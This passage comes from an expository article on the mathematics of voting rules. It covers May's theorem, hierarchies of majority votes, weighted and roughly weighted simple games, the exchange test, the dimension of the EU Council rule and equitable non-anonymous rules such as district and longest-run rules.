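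The condition also implies that simple majority, which is May's rule, is the only anonymous representative system, even though majority votes can produce a very large number of neutral rules. Suppose five voters divide 3–2 in favour of the first alternative and an anonymous representative system returns a tie. Take five profiles in which the two opponents of the first alternative are voters 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 1, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. No voter is an opponent in two neighbouring profiles, including the last and the first, so the inequalities hold. Each voter supports the first alternative in three profiles and opposes it in two. The first alternative must therefore win in at least one profile, and by anonymity at every 3–2 division in its favour, which contradicts the tie. Similar circles of profiles exist for any lead and any number of abstentions, so the same argument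 applies whenever one alternative has more votes.

Fishburn also proved Murakami's conjecture that a neutral and positively responsive rule without a dictator is always a representative system. This follows easily from the dual partition condition. If the first alternative won at none of the profiles in the circle, monotonicity and neutrality would force a tie at all of them. Under positive responsiveness, any extra support would break a tie, so each inequality between these profiles would have to be an equality. With an odd number of profiles, this is possible only if everybody abstains throughout, but the dual partition condition assumes that somebody votes. The argument does not require the absence of a dictator, so dropping anonymity from May's theorem still leaves only rules that consist of majority votes.

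### How many levels are necessary?

Fishburn (1975), in *Three-valued representative systems*, showed that the hierarchy behind a rule for n voters never needs more than n − 1 levels, and that some rules need all n − 1 when n is at most four. He also showed that the number of levels a rule can need has no upper limit as n increases, and conjectured that this number grows more slowly than n. Keiding (1984) proved the conjecture in *Heights of Representative Systems* by translating the problem into one about proper simple games. Brams and Fishburn report his bound as log₂(n(n − 1)) + 5, which allows at most 18 levels for 100 voters.

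This bound holds only if councils can be any size. If every council has three seats, a hierarchy with t levels has 3ᵗ seats at the bottom. 100 voters can fill those seats in 100^(3ᵗ) ways, so such hierarchies produce at most that many rules. But there are at least 2^(C(100, 50)/2) monotone, neutral and resolute rules for 100 voters with strict ballots, because a rule can follow the majority whenever there is one and choose separately, for each way of splitting the voters 50–50, which half wins. Some of these rules therefore need at least 59 levels of three-member councils. By a similar count, Loeb finds that the largest number of levels needed grows at least as fast as about 0.63n.

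## Which rules can be written with weights and a threshold?

Hierarchies of majority votes can produce every neutral, monotone and resolute rule on strict ballots, but some of these rules need many levels. A weighted rule uses a single vote in which some voters can count for more than others. Each voter i has a weight wᵢ ≥ 0, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a threshold q. A simple game is weighted if some choice of weights and threshold gives exactly its winning coalitions.

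The four-voter rule, in which voter a breaks the ties of a simple majority vote, is weighted. Voter a has weight 2, voters b, c and d have weight 1 each, and the threshold is 3. Voter a wins with any one other voter, and b, c and d win together. Voter a alone has a weight of 2, as does any pair of the others, so neither reaches the threshold.

A neutral rule has the same winning coalitions for both alternatives, so both face the same threshold, which must be high enough that they can't both reach it. If it is just above half of the total weight, the side with more weight wins, and the rule is

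f(x) = sgn(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ).

Equal weights give simple majority, and the four-voter rule is sgn(2xₐ + x_b + x_c + x_d). A higher threshold, as in the unanimity rule, can produce a tie even when one side has more weight. Resolute rules never need a higher threshold. Hausmann (2015), in *Counting polygon spaces, Boolean functions and majority games*, proves that a weighted game is self-dual exactly when the threshold can be set to half the total weight and no coalition has exactly that weight.

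Many different weights give the same rule. If b, c and d each have weight 1, voter a can have any weight strictly between 1 and 3. With weight 1, a could not break ties, and with weight 3, a would tie against the other three. The weights of b, c and d can also differ. For example, weights of 5, 4, 3 and 3 with a threshold of 8 give the four-voter rule too. Hausmann treats each list of weights as a point in space. The planes on which some coalition weighs the same as its complement divide this space into chambers, and all the points in one chamber give the same rule.

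A voter's weight can therefore be a poor guide to their influence. In the European Economic Community of 1957, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium two each, and Luxembourg one, with a threshold of 12. Kurz (2012), in *On the Inverse Power Index Problem*, points out that Luxembourg's vote never mattered. The other five countries had even weights, so their votes for a proposal always totalled either at least 12 or at most 10.

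Some rules are weighted although they are not usually stated that way. If abstentions are ignored, a resolution of the United Nations Security Council needs the support of nine of the 15 members, including all five permanent ones. *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule* (Ley and Merkert, 2026) gives each permanent member weight 10 and each other member weight 1, with a threshold of 54. *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games* (Gvozdeva and Slinko, 2009) uses weights of 7 and 1 and a threshold of 39. If each permanent member has weight P and each other member has weight 1, the threshold is 5P + 4. Without one permanent member, the remaining members have a total weight of 4P + 10, which is below the threshold when P is greater than 6, so each permanent member has a veto.

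### The exchange test

Giving suitable weights proves that a rule is weighted. Proving that no weights exist is less direct, because nobody can try them all.

No weights and threshold q can represent the rule of the firm whose proposals need a manager from each of two departments, {a, b} and {c, d}. The coalitions {a, c} and {b, d} both win, but swapping b and c turns them into {a, b} and {c, d}, which both lose. The swap doesn't change the total weight of the four managers, yet that total would have to be at least 2q because the first two coalitions win and less than 2q because the other two lose.

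An exchange of length j redistributes the members of j winning coalitions, which may repeat, to form j losing coalitions, with each voter belonging to as many coalitions after as before. The general theorem is that a simple game is weighted if and only if it allows no exchange. Calvin Elgot and C. K. Chow found this test around 1960 while studying switching circuits, and Alan Taylor and William Zwicker discovered it independently in 1992.

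One direction follows by the same argument as for the firm. Suppose a rule has weights and a threshold q, and an exchange turns j winning coalitions into j losing ones. The winning coalitions together weigh at least jq, and the losing ones together weigh less than jq. But each voter appears equally often in both lists, so the two totals must be equal, which is a contradiction.

For the converse, treat each coalition as a point with n coordinates, where coordinate i is 1 if voter i belongs to the coalition and 0 otherwise. Weights and a threshold define a plane with all the winning points on one side and all the losing points on the other. If no such plane exists, then by a standard theorem on linear inequalities, some weighted average of winning points equals some weighted average of losing points. Because all the coordinates are whole numbers, the coefficients in both averages can be chosen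 to be rational. Multiplying them by a common denominator gives the number of times to list each coalition. The result is an exchange, since the list of winning coalitions and the list of losing coalitions have equal length and contain each voter equally often.

If the plane gives a voter a negative weight, removing that voter from a winning coalition increases the coalition's total weight, so the coalition still wins. The voter therefore never affects the outcome and can have weight 0 instead.

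The nine-voter district rule fails the test. Let the districts be {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. The coalitions {1, 2, 4, 5} and {4, 6, 7, 8} both win, because each has two members in each of two districts. Swapping 5 and 7 gives {1, 2, 4, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 8}, which both lose, because each has a majority in only one district. The district rule therefore cannot be written with weights and a threshold.

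Most unweighted games have an exchange of length 2, but some have only longer ones. Gvozdeva and Slinko construct a game for nine voters with weights 1, 2, 5, 6, 10, 106, 105, 100 and 101. Coalitions above 112 win and coalitions below 112 lose. Eight coalitions weigh exactly 112:

- {4, 6}, {2, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 4, 8} and {1, 5, 9} win.
- {1, 3, 6}, {1, 4, 7}, {2, 5, 8} and {3, 4, 9} lose.

Each voter appears equally often in both lists, so this is an exchange of length 4. No shorter exchange exists. The two sides of an exchange have equal weight, so any exchange can use only these eight coalitions. Voters 6 to 9 each appear in one coalition on each list, which determines how the coalitions pair up. Voters 1 to 5 appear equally often on both sides only when all four pairs are present.

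The same construction gives games whose shortest exchange has length about half the number of voters, so no fixed length is enough for electorates of every size. Gvozdeva and Slinko prove that an unweighted game with n voters always has an exchange of length at most (n + 1)n^(n/2). For nine voters this bound is 196,830, while Taylor and Zwicker's earlier bound, 2^(2ⁿ), has 155 digits.

### Comparing voters

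Voter i is at least as desirable as voter j if every winning coalition that contains j but not i still wins when i replaces j. In a weighted game, a heavier voter is at least as desirable as a lighter one, so any two voters are comparable. Game theorists call a game with this property complete.

The district rule is not complete, because voter 7 cannot replace 5 in the winning coalition {1, 2, 4, 5}, and 5 cannot replace 7 in the winning coalition {4, 6, 7, 8}. Two voters are incomparable exactly when swapping them between two winning coalitions can make both coalitions lose. As *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016) points out, every difficult case is therefore a complete game, in which no such swap exists.

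A complete game can still be unweighted. Suppose a committee with two chairs and four ordinary members passes a motion if at least three people support it, including a chair. A chair can always replace an ordinary member in a winning coalition, so any two members are comparable. But one chair with two ordinary members wins, and so does the other chair with the remaining two. Swapping the first chair's two supporters for the second chair leaves one coalition of the two chairs and another of the four ordinary members, and both lose.

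### Counting winning coalitions

The Chow parameters also identify each weighted game. They are the total number of winning coalitions and, for each voter, the number that contain that voter. In the four-voter rule, eight coalitions win. Voter a belongs to seven of them, and each other voter belongs to five.

Chow proved that no other game has the same parameters as a given weighted game. Suppose a different game H had the same parameters as a weighted game G. After we remove the coalitions that win in both games, the remaining winning coalitions of G and of H are equally numerous and contain each voter equally often. But the remaining coalitions of H all lose in G, so the two collections form an exchange in G, which is impossible because G is weighted.

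This theorem settles a conjecture from Fried's *What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026). A swing for a voter is a losing coalition that wins if the voter joins. For each simple game, Fried tabulates how many swings of each size each voter has, and finds that 2,524 of the 7,579 simple games for five voters have the same table as another game. None of the 2,524 is weighted. Fried conjectured that a weighted game never shares its table with another simple game, whatever the number of voters.

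The conjecture is true because the table determines the Chow parameters. A voter's total number of swings is the number of winning coalitions that include that voter minus the number that don't. We can also use the table to count the winning coalitions of each size, starting with the smallest size. This works because when one member leaves a winning coalition, the rest either lose, which is a swing for that member, or form a smaller winning coalition that has already been counted.

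The Chow parameters identify a weighted game but do not directly give its weights. In the four-voter rule, a has six swings and the others have two each. If these counts were the weights, a would tie 6 to 6 against the other three, who should win under the rule.

### How many rules are weighted?

Of the 7,579 simple games for five voters, 3,285 (43%) are weighted. Fried also counts 2,645 proper games, of which 1,683 (64%) are weighted. All 81 self-dual games are weighted, because unweighted self-dual games first appear with six voters, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found.

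The share of games that are weighted falls very quickly as the number of voters grows. The table below uses Kurz's figures. The second column counts games with named voters, and the next two columns treat games that differ only in the voters' names as one game. Multiplying the number of weighted games counted this way by n! gives an upper limit on the number of weighted games with named voters, and so on their share.

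| Voters | Simple games | Complete, up to renaming | Weighted, up to renaming | Weighted share of simple games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,579 | 117 | 117 | 43% |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 1,171 | 1,111 | under 11% |
| 7 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 44,313 | 29,373 | under 0.007% |
| 8 | 5.6 × 10²² | 16,175,188 | 2,730,164 | under 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 9 | over 10⁴² | 284,432,730,174 | 989,913,344 | under 4 × 10⁻²⁸ |

There are at most 2^(n² − n + 2) weighted games with n voters, so the exponent grows at most quadratically in n. There are far more simple games. For even n, choosing which coalitions of exactly half the voters win is enough to give 2^C(n, n/2) of them.

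Even complete games are rarely weighted once the electorate is large enough. Every complete game with up to five voters is weighted, but with nine voters only about one in 290 is. In Hausmann's counts, which also treat games that differ only in the voters' names as the same, every complete self-dual game with up to eight voters is weighted. A neutral, monotone and resolute rule for at most eight voters is therefore weighted whenever all its voters are comparable. With nine voters, 175,428 of the 319,124 complete self-dual games are weighted, and with ten, about 53 million of 1.2 billion are.

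### Coherent majorities

In *The Measurable Majority*, Moss and Pedersen give a test for neutral rules in which a coalition wins exactly when it has more than half of the total weight. A coalition ties if neither it nor its complement wins. Their coherence axiom applies to any list of coalitions, with repeats allowed, in which each coalition wins or ties. If no voter belongs to more than half of the coalitions on the list, then all the coalitions must tie, and every voter must belong to exactly half.

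Any rule of the form sgn(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) with positive weights is coherent. Suppose a list has k coalitions. Each has at least half of the total weight, so their weights add up to at least k/2 times the total. But no voter belongs to more than k/2 of them, so their weights also add up to at most k/2 times the total. The sum is therefore exactly k/2 times the total, which is possible only if every coalition has exactly half of the weight and every voter belongs to exactly half of the coalitions. Moss and Pedersen prove the converse with a separating plane, as in the exchange test.

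Unanimity among three voters is weighted but not coherent. The coalitions {1}, {2} and {3} all tie, but each voter belongs to only one of them. The rule fails the axiom because its threshold is higher than half.

For self-dual games, coherence and the exchange test are equivalent. Moss and Pedersen's example has six voters, numbered 1 to 6. Any four voters win, and three win if their numbers add up to an even number. The six numbers add up to 21, so exactly one of any two complementary groups of three wins. Swapping 2 and 5 between the winning coalitions {1, 2, 3} and {1, 5, 6} gives {1, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 6}, which both lose. Their complements, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 4, 5}, therefore win. Every voter appears exactly twice in these two coalitions and the original two, which violates coherence because all four win.

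This example also disproves a theorem that the philosopher Patrick Suppes stated in 1974. He gave six axioms for judgements that an event is "more likely than not" and said that they guarantee a probability measure that matches these judgements. If we treat coalitions as events, the six-voter rule satisfies his axioms, but no such measure exists.

Coherence imposes infinitely many requirements, one for each length of list. Moss and Pedersen conjecture that no limit on the length is enough for all electorates. As evidence, they give another six-voter rule and say that its incoherence can be shown only with lists of six or more coalitions. This is a mistake, because the four coalitions {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 6} all win under that rule and together contain each voter exactly twice.

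The conjecture is nevertheless true, and it follows from Gvozdeva and Slinko's games with long exchanges. If k winning coalitions violate coherence in a self-dual game, their complements all lose and contain each voter at least as often as the winning coalitions do. Removing the surplus members from the complements gives an exchange of length k. So if a self-dual game has only long exchanges, only long lists of winning coalitions can violate coherence.

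The last step is to make the games self-dual. A game with no exchange of length 2 is proper or strong, since otherwise two complementary winning coalitions could turn into two complementary losing ones. If the game is not proper, its dual is proper and has exchanges of the same lengths. Adding a new voter who breaks every tie makes the proper game self-dual and creates no shorter exchanges. Given any exchange in the enlarged game, replacing each coalition that contains the new voter with its complement and moving it to the other list gives an exchange of the same length among the original voters.

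In Moss and Pedersen's version of May's theorem, simple majority is the only anonymous coherent rule. If a coalition with at most half of the voters won, then by anonymity a coalition of the same size with none of the same members would also win. Because the two would share no voters, coherence would require both to tie, which is a contradiction.

Suppose that a coalition A with more than half of the voters did not win. Then no coalition of the same size or smaller could win, so A's complement would tie. If one member left A, the remaining members would also tie, because neither they nor their complement would outnumber A. But the voter who left would belong to neither A's original complement nor the remaining members, and coherence requires every voter to belong to exactly one of these two tied coalitions.

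Coherence replaces both neutrality and positive responsiveness here, but it is more demanding than the two together. With strict ballots, every coherent rule satisfies both conditions, so this version follows from May's theorem. The district rule also satisfies both but is not coherent. Coherence gives a simple description of the rules that remain when anonymity is dropped. They are the weighted majorities, whereas neutrality and positive responsiveness also allow rules that cannot be written with weights.

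### Rules that are almost weighted

Equal weights determine the outcome of the six-voter rule based on even sums except for groups of three, since four or more voters always win and two or fewer always lose. Gvozdeva and Slinko study such rough weights, under which coalitions above the threshold win, those below it lose, and those exactly at it may do either. All self-dual games for up to six voters have rough weights.

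One rule for seven voters is an exception. Its minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 7}, {1, 5, 6}, {2, 6, 7} and {1, 3, 7}. These are the lines of a geometric figure called the Fano plane, which Gvozdeva and Slinko use as their example. With rough weights, each line would weigh at least as much as its complement. Every voter belongs to three lines and four complements, so adding the seven comparisons would make three times the total weight at least four times the total weight. Every weight would then be zero, and no threshold could separate the winning coalitions from the losing ones.

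*Large player classes and approximately weighted voting* (Einy and Haimanko, 2026) shows that some large games come close to having weights. It compares coalitions as well as individual voters, treating coalition A as at least as desirable as B if every group outside both that wins together with B also wins together with A. Every two coalitions are comparable exactly when the game has no exchange of length 2. All games without such an exchange are weighted if they have up to eight voters, but some with nine are not.

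Einy and Haimanko measure how far a game is from being weighted by choosing weights that add up to 1 and minimise the largest amount by which a losing coalition outweighs a winning one. If all coalitions are comparable and the voters fall into d classes of equally desirable voters, with at least m voters in each, this minimum is at most (log₂ d + 2)/m. For three classes of 1,000 voters, the bound is about 0.36% of the total weight. If the number of classes stays bounded as m grows, the share of coalitions that the best weights misclassify also tends to zero.

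The excess can remain above zero however large the classes are. Einy and Haimanko give an example with three classes of m voters each, where a voter weighs 20, 15 or 12 depending on the class. A coalition wins if it weighs 59 or at least 61, but loses if it weighs exactly 60. When m is at least 5, no choice of weights reduces the excess below 1/(47m).

Comparability between individual voters is not enough for this result. Suppose a committee has 2m senior and 2m junior members, and a motion needs votes from at least m + 1 seniors and at least 2m + 1 votes in total. Any two members are comparable, but the excess approaches one sixth of the total weight as m grows. The result also does not apply to the district rule, even with very large districts, because voters in different districts are not comparable.

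### How hard is it to find weights?

A computer can look for weights and a threshold by linear programming, a standard method for solving linear inequalities, with one inequality for each coalition. Freixas and colleagues show that testing whether a game is weighted takes polynomial time if the input lists all the winning coalitions, all the losing ones, only the minimal winning ones or only the maximal losing ones. This is less obvious for the two shorter lists, because converting one into the other can take exponential time. For example, if 2n voters form n pairs and a coalition wins if it contains a complete pair, there are n minimal winning coalitions but 2ⁿ maximal losing ones, each with one voter from every pair.

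Polynomial time here is relative to the length of the list, which can be enormous. Simple majority among 101 voters has about 2 × 10²⁹ minimal winning coalitions. Weights are a far shorter description, but they make other questions hard. Deciding whether two sets of weights give the same game is coNP-complete, and so is deciding whether a game given by weights is self-dual, so nobody knows a method for either problem that is efficient in every case.

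If a game has no weights, several weighted games together can still describe it. For each losing coalition L, take the game in which a coalition wins if it has at least one member outside L. This game is weighted, since we can give weight 1 to everybody outside L and weight 0 to everybody in L, and set the threshold at 1. A coalition that wins in all these games is not contained in any losing coalition, so it wins in the original game. A game's dimension is the smallest number of weighted games that describe it in this way. The firm with two departments has dimension 2, with one weighted game for each department.

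The dimension of the Council of the European Union is much harder to find. When the Council had 28 member states, a proposal needed either 16 states with at least 65% of the population, or at least 25 states of any size. In 2015, Sascha Kurz and Stefan Napel showed that the dimension was between 7 and 13,368 for the 2014 population figures, and challenged others to find it. Later work narrowed the range to between 8 and 24. The lower limit comes from 15 losing coalitions. If two losing coalitions can swap members to become two winning ones, no single weighted game can reject both while accepting every winning coalition. Extending this argument to larger groups of coalitions shows that seven weighted games cannot reject all 15.

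Ley and Merkert found eight weighted games that together give the Council's rule, so its dimension is exactly 8. As far as they know, no other voting rule used by a major political institution has such a high dimension.

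## Can voters be equal without anonymity?

No voter has a better position than any other in the nine-voter district rule, although the rule is neither weighted nor anonymous. In *Equitable Voting Rules*, Bartholdi and colleagues formalise this kind of equality as a condition weaker than anonymity. They call a rule equitable if, for any two voters v and w, some permutation of all the voters moves v into w's place and never changes a result.

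### The symmetries of a rule

A symmetry of a voting rule is a permutation of the voters that leaves the result the same in every profile. The symmetries of a rule form a mathematical group, because reversing a symmetry or carrying out two in succession gives another symmetry. An anonymous rule has all n! permutations as symmetries. A dictatorship has the (n − 1)! permutations that leave the dictator in place. The four-voter rule in which a breaks ties has only six, which rearrange b, c and d but not a.

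A group of permutations is transitive if it can move any voter into any other voter's place. A rule is therefore equitable exactly when its symmetry group is transitive. (This has nothing to do with transitive preferences.)

In the nine-voter rule, with districts {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, swapping voters 1 and 2 never changes the result, because both vote in the same district. Swapping only voters 1 and 4 can change the result, but swapping the entire first and second districts cannot, and it also puts voter 1 in voter 4's place. Combining swaps within districts and swaps of entire districts can move any voter to any other voter's place without changing the result, so the rule is equitable.

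The rule is not anonymous. If voters 1 to 5 support the first alternative and the other four oppose it, the first alternative wins two districts and the election. If voters 5 and 9 swap votes, the first alternative still has five supporters but wins only the first district. Of the 362,880 permutations of nine voters, 1,296 are symmetries of the rule. These combine the six rearrangements within each of the three districts with the six rearrangements of the districts themselves.

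Packel (1980), in *Transitive Permutation Groups and Equipotent Voting Rules*, called this condition equipotency, and Gendler (2024), in *Condorcet cycle elections with influential voting blocs*, calls it "transitive anonymity". John Isbell had studied an equivalent condition in 1960. Packel observed that May's theorem no longer singles out simple majority if equipotency replaces anonymity. Adding two further conditions restores the result.

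### Voters and roles

People often design a voting rule before they know who will use it. Before appointing a hiring committee, a university might decide that the chair will choose the candidate and the other members will vote only if the chair is indifferent. Bartholdi and colleagues therefore distinguish voters from roles, such as "chair" and "member 7". An abstract rule determines the result from the vote cast in each role, and it becomes a voting rule for particular people once each of them has a role.

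In these terms, a rule is anonymous if and only if every assignment of people to roles produces the same voting rule. It is equitable if and only if all roles are equivalent. Given any assignment, we can then find another that gives Alex whichever other role we choose and produces the same voting rule. Somebody who knew the full table of profiles and results could not work out Alex's role from it. In the hiring committee, they could tell from the table who the chair is.

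There are 362,880 ways to assign nine people to the nine places in the district rule. These assignments produce only 280 different voting rules, one for each way of dividing them into three districts of three people. Each rule comes from 1,296 assignments, and each person occupies each of the nine places in 144 of those.

Voters with equal roles have equal influence by any measure that treats the other voters alike, such as the chance of casting a decisive vote when everybody votes at random. The converse is false. Bhatnagar (2019), in *Voting Rules That Are Unbiased But Not Transitive-Symmetric*, constructs a rule for 11 voters that gives everybody the same chance of being decisive but has no symmetry other than leaving everyone in place.

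### How small can a winning coalition be?

Equity allows many rules besides districts, and many of them can be built from a list of coalitions in which every two share a voter. If all the members of a listed coalition vote for the same alternative, that alternative wins. Otherwise, simple majority decides. The shared voter ensures that two listed coalitions never unanimously support opposite alternatives.

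Every rule of this kind is neutral and positively responsive. To check positive responsiveness, suppose the first alternative wins or ties and then gains support. No listed coalition was united against it before, and none is now. If a listed coalition is now united for it, the first alternative wins. If not, the majority decides the result both before and after the change, and the extra support breaks a tie in its favour or widens its lead. The rule is also equitable if permutations that preserve the list can move any voter into any other's place.

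In the cross-committee rule, every voter belongs to one "row" committee and one "column" committee. Suppose a university has 100 professors in ten departments of ten, and ten university-wide committees that each contain one professor from every department. Each listed coalition consists of a whole department and a whole committee, and its 19 members can defeat the other 81 professors if they vote together. Any two of these coalitions overlap, because each department shares a member with each committee. Rearranging the departments or the committees never changes a result, so all 100 professors have the same role.

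With n voters in a square grid, such a coalition has 2√n − 1 members. If n is not a square number, the grid has to be a rectangle, and if n is prime, the voters cannot form a grid. The longest-run rule works for every n. It places the voters in a circle, and the longest run of neighbours who vote the same way decides the result. If two or more runs tie for longest, simple majority decides.

This definition needs a small repair, because the rule is not always monotone when two runs on the same side are equally long. Suppose 16 voters in a circle vote

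− − − + + − − − + + − + + − + +

The longest runs are two runs of three votes, both for the second alternative, so the majority decides. Each side has eight votes, so the result is a tie. If the second voter switches to the first alternative, only one run of three is left, and the second alternative wins despite losing a supporter. The rule avoids this problem if it compares the longest run on each side and uses simple majority when they are equally long. An extra vote can't shorten an alternative's longest run or lengthen its opponent's, and if the two are equally long both before and after the change, the extra vote counts towards the majority.

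Let s be √n rounded up. A coalition wins under this rule if it contains s neighbours and every s-th voter around the rest of the circle, because its opponents never have s voters in a row. Such a coalition needs at most 2s − 1 members, so for every n, some equitable, neutral and positively responsive rule has a winning coalition of size 2⌈√n⌉ − 1. With 16 voters, for example, seven can defeat nine.

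Districts require larger coalitions. With a single level of equal districts, a winning coalition needs more than half of the voters in more than half of the districts, and so more than a quarter of the electorate. Nesting the districts lowers this share. If 27 voters form three regions, each with three districts of three voters, a coalition of eight can win by having two voters in each of two districts in each of two regions. If the electorate is divided into threes t times, there are n = 3ᵗ voters and the smallest winning coalition has 2ᵗ members, which is n^(log₃ 2), or about n^0.63.

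Bartholdi and colleagues prove that no equitable system of nested districts can have a smaller winning coalition. Each level with d groups multiplies the size of the electorate by d and the size of the smallest winning coalition by the first whole number above d/2. This second factor is always at least d^0.63, and the two are equal only when d is 3. The result depends on equity. If 1,000 voters form three districts, two of which have one voter each, those two voters win whenever they agree.

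| Voters | √n, rounded up | Longest run, 2⌈√n⌉ − 1 | Nested groups of three | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 27 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| 81 | 9 | 17 | 16 | 41 |
| 243 | 16 | 31 | 32 | 122 |
| 59,049 | 243 | 485 | 1,024 | 29,525 |

### Why fewer than √n voters can never win

The second column of the table gives a lower limit for every equitable rule. The proof is easiest when the voters sit in a circle and rotating the circle never changes a result, as under the longest-run rule.

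Let S be a winning coalition with s members. Rotating S by k places gives another winning coalition, which must share a voter with S, since two disjoint winning coalitions could support different alternatives. Two members of S are therefore exactly k places apart. This is true for each of the n − 1 rotations that move the voters. S has s(s − 1) ordered pairs of different members, and each pair accounts for one rotation, so s(s − 1) ≥ n − 1, which implies s² ≥ n.

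The seven-voter rule based on the Fano plane reaches this limit. Its smallest winning coalitions are the rotations of {1, 2, 4} around a circle of seven. The distances between the members of {1, 2, 4} are 1, 2 and 3 in one direction and 6, 5 and 4 in the other, so each distance from 1 to 6 occurs exactly once. Bartholdi and colleagues extend the construction to n = q² + q + 1 voters for any prime q, with winning coalitions of q + 1 voters, which is √n rounded up. With 31 voters, for example, some coalitions of six can win.

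The argument for circles also applies to some less obvious rules. If n is prime, the voters of any equitable rule can sit in such a circle. The voters of the nine-voter district rule can too, in the order 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6, 9, because moving everyone one place then turns each district into another.

Some equitable rules have no such circle. Bartholdi and colleagues handle them by counting symmetries, but a shorter count by Bhatnagar is enough. Let k be the size of the smallest winning coalitions and m their number, so that they have mk memberships in total. Each symmetry maps smallest winning coalitions to smallest winning coalitions, so in an equitable rule every voter belongs to the same number of them, mk/n. The k members of any one of these coalitions therefore have mk²/n memberships in total. Each of the m coalitions shares at least one member with this one and so accounts for at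 least one of those memberships. Hence mk²/n ≥ m, which again gives k² ≥ n.

### Equality for pairs and larger groups

Equal roles for individuals do not imply equal roles for groups. In the district rule, voters 1 and 2 can decide a district together, but voters 1 and 4 cannot. Gendler describes this as the difference between full anonymity and the weaker condition, under which some sets of k voters can form stronger blocs than other sets of the same size.

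Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule k-equitable if its symmetries can move any k voters, in any order, into the places of any other k. Equity is the case k = 1, and anonymity is the case k = n. The district rule is not 2-equitable, because no symmetry moves two voters from the same district into different districts. The cross-committee rule for 100 professors also fails, since some pairs share a department and others share nothing. The seven-voter rule is 2-equitable, so rules other than majority can also treat all pairs equally.

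Such exceptions are rare. For almost every n, simple majority is the only 2-equitable, neutral and positively responsive rule. "Almost every" means that the share of exceptions among the numbers from 1 to N tends to zero as N grows. With 6-equity, there are no exceptions from six voters upwards. (With fewer than six voters the condition is empty.)

Both results depend on which groups of permutations are possible. For almost every n, only the group of all permutations and the group of even permutations (those made up of an even number of swaps) can move any pair of voters into the places of any other pair. The even permutations are enough to give anonymity when there are at least four voters. Each voter has only three options, including abstention, so at least two voters must vote the same way. Swapping those two before an odd permutation doesn't change the profile, but it makes the combined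 permutation even. The result therefore stays the same under odd permutations too, and May's theorem applies.

The list of possible groups comes from the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. For k = 6, the only candidates are the group of all permutations and the group of even permutations. For k = 4 and k = 5 there are a few others, called Mathieu groups, which permute at most 24 objects, so 4-equity is enough when there are more than 24 voters. One of the Mathieu groups permutes 23 objects and preserves a collection of 253 sets of seven, every two of which overlap. Applying the construction above to this collection gives a 4-equitable rule under which seven of 23 voters can win.

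The exceptions for 2-equity become rare only slowly as the electorate grows. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that, for any group of m permutations of n voters with m above 2, some neutral, positively responsive rule has all of these permutations among its symmetries and has a winning coalition of at most 2√n log m + 2 voters. If n is prime, we can number the voters from 0 to n − 1 and take the n(n − 1) permutations that send x to the remainder when ax + b is divided by n, where a is not 0. These permutations can move any pair of voters to any other pair. For primes above 5,000, the winning coalition is smaller than half of the electorate, so the rule is not simple majority. A similar result gives 3-equitable exceptions when n is one more than a large prime. Near one million, about one number in seven is a prime or one more than a prime. A constitution that guaranteed only 2-equity would therefore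 allow rules other than simple majority at many realistic electorate sizes.

### Equal roles require equal weights

A voting rule can abandon anonymity by giving voters unequal weights or by giving them equal roles in a complicated structure, but it cannot do both. If an equitable rule can be written with weights and a threshold, it can also be written with equal weights, so it is a quota rule.

To prove this, let q be the threshold and g any symmetry of the rule, and give each voter i the weight of voter g(i). The new weights describe the same rule, because g turns winning coalitions into winning coalitions and losing ones into losing ones. Now average the weights over all the symmetries. For each symmetry, a winning coalition has a total weight of at least q and a losing coalition has a total below q. The same is true of the averaged weights, so they also describe the rule.

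Because the rule is equitable, the same number of symmetries move voter i to j for every j. (Following each symmetry that moves i to j by a fixed symmetry that moves j to j′ gives the symmetries that move i to j′.) Every voter's average weight over these symmetries is therefore the total weight divided by n. With equal weights, only the size of a coalition matters, so the rule is anonymous.

For example, three voters might have weights of 3, 2 and 2, with a threshold of 4. Any two of them win together and none wins alone, so all six permutations of the voters are symmetries. Averaging gives each voter a weight of 7/3. Two voters then have a total of 14/3, which is above 4, and one voter still has less than 4, so the rule is unchanged.

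Gendler proves a similar result for elections with three alternatives. In a weighted Borda count, some voters' points count for more than others'. If a voting rule satisfies transitive anonymity and agrees with a weighted Borda count whenever that count produces a winner between two alternatives, it also agrees with the unweighted Borda count whenever that count produces one.

An equitable rule therefore has a weighted form only if it is a quota rule. This explains why the district rule failed the exchange test. It also shows, without a search for an exchange, that the cross-committee rule with 100 voters has no weighted form.

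Averaging also works for rough weights, which leave open what happens to coalitions exactly at the threshold. If the rough weights are equal, coalitions of one particular size may win or lose, while all larger ones win and all smaller ones lose. If the game is also self-dual, the majority must win, and only a tie can go either way. The district rule lets four voters defeat five, so it doesn't have rough weights either.

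### Are equal roles enough?

Gendler says the main disadvantage of equitable rules that are not anonymous is that voters have less influence if they live outside a "swing" constituency. Suppose again that voters 1 to 5 support the first alternative and 6 to 9 oppose it. The first district votes 3–0, the second 2–1 and the third 0–3. If voter 4 or 5 switches sides, the second alternative wins, but if voter 1, 2 or 3 switches, the first alternative still wins.

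This cannot happen under an anonymous rule. If two people vote the same way, swapping them leaves the profile unchanged, so a change of vote by either has the same effect. Anonymity therefore gives people who vote the same way equal influence in every profile, while equity only equalises voters' influence across all profiles taken together. Equity may be enough for someone who does not yet know how the others will vote, but voters in a safe constituency usually do know.

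A different worry is that small winning coalitions let a small minority decide the outcome. In an earlier version of their paper, Bartholdi and colleagues concluded that "procedural fairness can coexist with the empowerment of a small minority". In the published version, they add that √n can be a large number. It is only ten people in a department of 100, but nearly 12,000 in an electorate of 140 million. They also point out that a united bloc of about this size can often control a simple majority vote if everybody else votes at random. With 140 million voters, a bloc of 12,000 would get its way about 84% of the time.

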